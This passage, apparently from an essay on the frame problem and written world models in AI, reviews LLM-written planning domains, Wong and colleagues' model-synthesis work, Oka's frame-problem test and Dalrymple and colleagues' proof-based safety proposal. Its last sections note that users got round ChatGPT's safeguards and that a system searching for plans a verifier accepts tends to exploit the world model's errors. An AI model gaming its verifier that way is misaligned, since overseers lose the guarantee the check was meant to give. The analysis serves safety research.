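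Most of the checks in the last column share this weakness. A failed prediction may reveal a false rule, and a poor score may lead to the removal of a useless predicate, but when a fact is missing, there is no text for a person to correct and often no prediction that could fail. A person reading Guan and colleagues' PDDL file has the best chance of noticing that it doesn't mention the floor, because she can compare the file with what she knows about the building.

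In the ARC-AGI-3 agents, the same system writes the model of the game, plans with it and makes the moves, so the agent chooses its own frame. This removes a safeguard, because if the agent mistakes a feature of the screen for decoration, the same agent decides whether to look at it again. Rodionov's verifiers and simplification prompts add some outside control, although the agent could ignore the verifiers.

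In the other four systems the claim is true, but it was already true before language models existed. Engineers have always written the predicates for classical planners, so the language model has taken over the engineer's decision, not the planner's. The engineer knew the building, could explain why she had included a precondition, and might be held responsible for a broken parcel. A language model may know more than she does about floors in general, but the same model can write frames for thousands of buildings and repeat a mistake in all of them.

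### A language model for relevance and a program for reasoning

People might also think by combining a trained response that supplies the frame with a conventional algorithm that reasons inside it. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* and call the combination a Model Synthesis Architecture. In principle, a person answering a question should take account of everything they know, but that would take far too much computation. They suggest that people instead gather the few facts that seem relevant, build a small temporary model from them, and reason correctly within that model.

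Their program answers questions about sports contests, such as who will win a canoe race given the results of earlier races. It works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the reported results and the questions into code, which refers to quantities that no one has defined yet.
2. The language model writes down background knowledge in sentences, for example that stronger athletes row faster, along with a list of which quantities depend on which.
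3. The language model turns these sentences into a probabilistic program, a program that draws random values, so that each run produces one possible version of events.
4. A standard algorithm runs the program many times, discards the runs that contradict the reported results, and takes the answers from the rest.

In the first two steps, the language model writes several candidates and scores them. In the third, the system accepts the first program that runs. The system uses no outside evidence about sport at any step, so the language model both proposes and selects the frame.

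The researchers compared the program's answers with those of people who read the same stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and a biathlon. Some stories explained exactly how strength and effort combine, and others only named these factors. A third set included remarks that other participants had made up, such as that an athlete had just had an energy drink or had rolled an ankle. About 80 people took part in each of the first two experiments and 20 in the third. Each story had eight questions about the athletes and future matches.

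The program's answers generally matched people's about as well as one half of the participants' answers matched the other half's. The same language model, Llama 3.1 70B, matched them less well when it answered directly or reasoned in words first. The difference was largest for the stories with made-up remarks and small for the biathlon.

One reason may be that the language model on its own sometimes overreacted to surprises. Wong and colleagues noticed cases in which it cancelled or reversed its judgment after a single defeat. Suppose the stronger of two rowers wins 80% of their races, and nobody knows beforehand which is stronger. After Alice has beaten Ben four times, the probability that she is stronger is 99.6%. If Ben then wins once, it falls only to 98.5%. A probabilistic program makes this update correctly if its assumptions are right.

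But the algorithm can't correct the assumptions. In one program, the language model wrote that an energy drink multiplies an athlete's pulling strength by 1.3, and in another that a pulled shoulder muscle multiplies it by 0.7. Nobody had measured either number, but the inference treated both as exact. The programs for the stories with remarks also often failed to represent that an injury in one match affects later matches, until the researchers supplied code for the order of events. Running the programs more often would not have revealed this omitted distinction.

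The experiments also measured agreement with people, not accuracy. If everyone assumes that wet floors are slippery, a program with the same assumption will score well, even for the building with the rubber floor. The participants' answers varied a lot, which makes it easier for a program's answers to fall within the human range. Wong and colleagues add that newer reasoning models would probably do better on their own and also write better programs, so the comparison could change in either direction.

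### Have language models solved the frame problem?

How a mind picks out the few facts that matter is a version of what philosophers call the frame problem. McCarthy and Hayes raised the original version in 1969 as a technical question about how to describe an action in logic without listing everything it leaves unchanged. Classical planners handle this by convention, assuming that an action changes only the statements its effects mention.

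The philosopher Daniel Dennett widened the problem in a 1984 essay, with a story about a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon carrying the battery. It knows the bomb is on the same wagon, but doesn't work out that the bomb will come too. Its designers build a second robot that considers all the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, as it starts a proof about the turning of the wheels. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it runs out of time because it examines thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore them.

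*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tested whether language models can do better. The prompt described ten things happening in a city, including a broken-down car, an apartment building that might collapse, children playing in a square and mimosa in bloom. The model had to say which of them matter to a visitor walking to the library and suggest a route. It then had to revise the route after learning that a path was closed and that the visitor also wanted to take a train to a museum. Each of 13 models answered five times, and ChatGPT-4o scored the answers out of 60.

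| Model | Average score out of 60 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 47.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 |
| Nine small open models | 0 to 28 |

Oka concludes cautiously that some models may be becoming able to deal with the problem. The evidence for even this is thin. Oka used only one task, and no human marked the answers. One of the tested models marked them, although Oka hid the models' names from it. Four of the small models also gave the same answer all five times, so each effectively contributed one result rather than five.

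The task was also easier than Dennett's because the prompt contained all the facts. The model had to sort a list of ten, whereas Dennett's robots had to pick out what mattered from everything they knew. Millière and Buckner point out that a high score can come from familiar material or superficial cues, which is a particular risk when a single prompt is used to test a general ability.

The systems in earlier sections provide better evidence. Language models avoid spending all their time on irrelevant details. GPT-4, for example, picked out the relevant objects on a table. But they still make the mistake of the robot that knew about the bomb and didn't use that knowledge. GPT-5.4 seems to have made this mistake in the kitchen tests, where a checklist removed most of the hidden failures from its plans.

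Language models can quickly give an often good answer about what is relevant, which earlier AI systems could not do. People also overlook things, and nobody concludes from this that they haven't solved the frame problem well enough to get by. But neither a person nor a language model can give a sign that the list of relevant things is complete.

### Proofs about a written model

Some researchers want to use written world models to prove that an AI system is safe, which makes an incomplete list more serious. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't give enough confidence in powerful systems, because testers may miss a failure. They cite ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before release, though users got around its safeguards within a day. They propose combining a world model, a precise definition of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets this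 definition or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

The proof is relative to the world model. Suppose the safety requirement is that the delivery robot never breaks a parcel, and the world model is the PDDL file in which the short route always works. No action in the file breaks a parcel, so a verifier can prove that always taking the short route is safe. The proof is correct, but the real robot breaks a parcel on 30% of days. To rule this out, Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every future effect relevant to safety, and to overestimate these effects where possible. No proof inside the model can show that the model meets this requirement, because the requirement is about how the model compares with the world.

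The proposal is still better than having no model. The researchers compare it with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. A bridge engineer's calculations also depend on a model of loads and materials, which doesn't make them worthless. But engineers could test that model on steel samples and thousands of bridges, and an AI system in a new environment won't have such a record.

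Engineers could write the world model by hand for some systems. For complicated environments, the researchers suggest several alternatives, including having language models write probabilistic programs, much as in Wong and colleagues' work. They rate this approach higher if human experts audit the result, and name predictive accuracy as one of its main difficulties. Auditing is a weaker safeguard when the errors are omissions, as they often were in the PDDL domains that language models wrote.

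Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for model error. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for $n$ steps within the model, then the system is safe for those $n$ steps in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The table applies this bound to a robot that works 250 days a year, with one step per day.

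| Chance that the model is wrong on a given day | Guaranteed chance of a safe year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 78% |
| 0.004% | 99% |

These are lower bounds, since a wrong model need not lead to harm. But to get the 99% in the last row, the engineer has to know that the model is wrong on no more than one day in 25,000. Showing this with 95% confidence by comparing the model with experience would take about 75,000 days without an error. The proof replaces tests of the robot with tests of the world model, which have the same problem with rare events.

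A world model can avoid precise predictions by being pessimistic. It can allow for the short route being slippery on any day, whatever the sensor reads. A verifier can then prove a robot safe only if it takes the long route every day, which earns 7 a day instead of 9.1. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of model for human behaviour, which they doubt any readable model could predict accurately. A pessimistic model protects against every hazard it includes, but not against one that nobody thought of, such as a lift on the long route that sometimes crushes parcels.

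The researchers give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated for any model to be good enough. First, a model can include its uncertainty, so that the guarantee is weaker where knowledge is poor. Second, an AI system that is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans must predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

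The point about uncertainty is right for the distinctions that a model contains. The argument from dangerous systems is weaker than it looks, because a harmful plan needs only one course of action that works, while a safety proof has to cover every course of action that might cause harm. A capable system's knowledge might also remain in its network in a form that no one can write down or check. The most convincing reply is that a world model makes assumptions explicit, so an auditor can read and dispute a rule that the short route always succeeds. But this reply applies more to false rules than to omissions.

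It also matters who writes the world model. If the system under test writes it, as the ARC-AGI-3 agents do, an error in the system's understanding can appear both in its plans and in the model meant to check them. If the system then searches for a plan that the verifier will accept, it will tend to find plans that rely on the model's errors, just as planners generally exploit errors in their favour. In this case it is safer for someone else to choose the frame, such as an engineer who has seen the corridor on a wet day.
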